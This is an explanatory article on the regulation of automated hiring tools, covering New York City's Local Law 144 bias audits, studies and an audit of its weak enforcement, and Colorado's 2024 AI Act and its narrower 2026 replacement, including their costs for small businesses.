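American employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination practice. A lower ratio suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look, but it is not proof. If the tool had passed three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, so a single hiring round is weak evidence. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

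The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. She may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. With enough applicants, a program that chose among them at random would usually get a ratio close to 1.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a low impact ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, however, so a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

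### Employers decide whether the law applies

Whether the law covers a tool depends on what "substantially" means. Under DCWP's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and an interview 30% each. It needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight, so the score does not outweigh anything and the employer needs no audit, even though a low score will sink many of its applicants too. The second employer does not have to publish anything or explain its reasoning to the city. (Federal agencies that decide a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact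 must at least put the reason in writing.)

This makes it hard to tell whether employers obey the law. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required disclosures in late 2023. The researchers randomly chose 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed any disclosures.

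Of the employers studied, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

Wright and colleagues warn against concluding from the missing audits that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The journalist Hilke Schellmann drew a similar conclusion from a separate count of 25 posted audits, telling Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* that "so few companies comply". But an employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or emailed its notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply. The researchers use the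 term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

The rate of compliance with the publication rule is unknown because there is no count of how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies can check.

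The study took place only a few months after enforcement began, and its sample leans towards professional jobs, so warehouses and restaurants may behave differently. Its finding about job seekers is more reliable, since trained students often failed to find a disclosure after clicking through 17 or more pages. Consumer Reports helped with the study, and its *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

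### Why the published audits look so good

The audits that employers did publish contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, interviewed people in the auditing business who said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some interviewees also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

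An employer may have a good financial reason to do that. The city can charge up to $1,500 a day per violation, so a violation that lasts a year could cost $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the other side's lawyers. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

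The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general, and they cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination. However, one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law, while still using them elsewhere.

### The Comptroller's audit

An agency with legal powers could get information that was unavailable to the students. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, whose staff had also criticised the state government's AI policy, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

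DCWP mainly waited for complaints and received hardly any. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance documents, counts two in two years. The auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

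Better call handling would probably have produced a few more complaints, but it would not have solved the main problem, which is that the law relies on applicants to report employers who break it by not telling them about a tool. DCWP's guide asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, which these applicants have no way to know.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data behind the audit and where the company had posted the results. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. According to DLA Piper, DCWP used neither its written procedure for such reviews nor its access to the city's technology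 office.

DCWP chose its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked employers that had already tried to comply and left out those that had published no audit, where serious violations seem more likely. Similarly, California's technology department interviewed mainly agencies that had reported a high-risk system.

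It is less clear whether DCWP lacked the power to look further. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no authority to investigate without a complaint. But the Comptroller's auditors found that it could, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that does bias audits. If the auditors are right, DCWP had a power it rarely used. DCWP did lack money and expertise. In testimony to the city council in June 2025, it said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this.

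### What the city has changed

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, track them, check that employers renew their audits every year, and consult the technology office. Its staff will also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

But the agency refused to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It said that its resources were limited, which is a fair reason, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because an agency that waits for complaints, through a helpline that loses most of them, would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

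The agency has changed since it wrote that reply. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP asks about them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech the week before a council hearing on AI in October.

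So far, though, most of DCWP's new initiatives concern prices, fees and subscriptions, and it is unclear whether the agency has brought a case under Local Law 144 this year. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The GUARD Act would not strengthen oversight of private employers, because it concerns the city's own agencies.

DCWP could pick 200 employers at random from those advertising jobs in the city and ask each what software it uses to screen applicants and how much weight it gives the result. This would provide the number that Wright and colleagues lacked. The city could also require every employer that uses a scoring tool to disclose this publicly, even if the employer thinks it needs no audit.

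### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, was much broader. It covered software that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It required organisations using such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. They also had to tell people about the software before a decision was made, and give anyone who received an unfavourable decision the reasons for it and a chance to appeal.

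The Act partly exempted small deployers. An organisation with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need the risk programme or its own impact assessment if it used the software as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. It still had to pass on any assessment the developer had supplied, take reasonable care, notify people and hear their appeals. A 12-person estate agency that screened tenants with bought software would have been spared most of the paperwork, but rejected applicants would have kept their rights to notice and appeal.

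No deployer ever had to comply with the Act, which was due to start in February 2026 before legislators postponed it to 30 June. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

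### What the replacement keeps

The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the risk programme, the impact assessment and the general duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly keeps deployers' duties to inform people and to reconsider decisions.

Before using a tool that "materially influences" a decision, a deployer must give clear notice, which can be a prominent link or sign. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the part the tool played in it. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. The affected person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Deployers must keep records for three years.

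That review is unusually well defined. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision and look at the original evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the deployer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 3,000 rejected applicants will probably argue that offering them reviews is not commercially reasonable.

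| | New York City | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool must matter | More than any other criterion, or enough to decide alone or overrule a person | Substantial factor | More than a minor factor, with an effect on the outcome |
| Bias test or assessment | Yearly audit, published in summary | Yearly impact assessment | None |
| Explanation after a refusal | No | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
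| Human review | No | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Small employers | Same duties | Partly exempt below 50 employees | Same duties |
| Start | July 2023 | Never | January 2027 |

Colorado's test is harder to avoid than New York's. The employer that gave the score a third of the weight would fall under the Colorado law, because a score that helps decide who gets an interview is more than a minor factor. A job applicant whom a program ranked fortieth out of fifty would learn that a program was involved, but not whether it ranks women lower than men, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure that. In New York, an applicant might find those measurements for a tool but never learn how the tool affected her application.

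The new law has no exemption for small employers, so it applies to businesses that would have escaped the old law's heaviest duties. But it has other gaps. It exempts most clinics and hospitals except when they hire people or decide who gets financial help, though they must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies. It also largely excludes fraud prevention, so it might not cover a score like Rotterdam's. The law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a county welfare office could argue that it doesn't meet that definition.

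Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the business 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This is reasonable for a small firm that didn't know about the law, and the 60-day rule expires in 2030. Staffing is a bigger concern. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an employee, or about two days a week. The department can also use its existing consumer protection staff, but two extra days a week is little time to oversee every employer, landlord and lender in the state. New York and Illinois, by contrast, charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them.

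An applicant cannot sue under the new law, but she can still sue for discrimination under older ones. The court then divides liability between the employer and the developer according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

Other states have also mostly chosen disclosure over testing. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law starting in October 2027 requires notices but no bias audits. Illinois has required notices since January 2026 but has postponed the detailed rules on what they must contain. It also prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees or applicants.

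### The cost for small businesses

Business groups attacked Colorado's 2024 Act for its broad risk management and assessment duties, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes. One argument for exempting small firms is that an assessment costs roughly the same whatever the firm's size. If it cost $8,000, a firm that hires four people a year would pay $2,000 per hire, while one that hires 4,000 would pay $2. The small firm also has no lawyer on staff and no access to the vendor's training data, so it might pay for a report that contains little information.

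If the firm gives up the software, its manager will skim the résumés herself. She has biases too, and neither Colorado nor New York City requires anyone to audit them. American law has long made allowances for small employers. The main federal statute on employment discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 employees.

Worker and civil rights groups generally reply that an applicant rejected by a biased program is harmed just as much when the employer is small. Small firms tend to buy the same few products. If 2,000 firms use one program and each has 50 applicants, the program screens 100,000 people, but no single firm has enough applicants to notice a pattern. The groups also point out that discrimination law is of little use to people who don't know that software rejected them.

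Sharing the cost would answer part of the business case. New York lets a vendor arrange one audit with data from many customers, and each customer that contributed data can rely on it. But pooled data can hide a problem at one firm. Suppose a small firm and a large one use the same tool for different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
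| Large firm | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 410 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The small firm can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, even though at its own business the tool selects women only 60% as often as men. An auditor could avoid this problem at little extra cost by reporting separate ratios for different kinds of job, but the city does not require it.

The cost argument is convincing for audits and assessments, which are expensive and which a vendor can often do better. It is much weaker for notices, because a firm can write a standard notice once and reuse it, and only the firm knows which applicants it screened. Colorado's 2024 Act made roughly this distinction, exempting small firms from the assessments but not from notifying people. The 2026 Act removed the assessments for all firms, but the difficulties of a 12-person firm do not justify exempting an employer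 with 50,000 staff from testing its software for bias.
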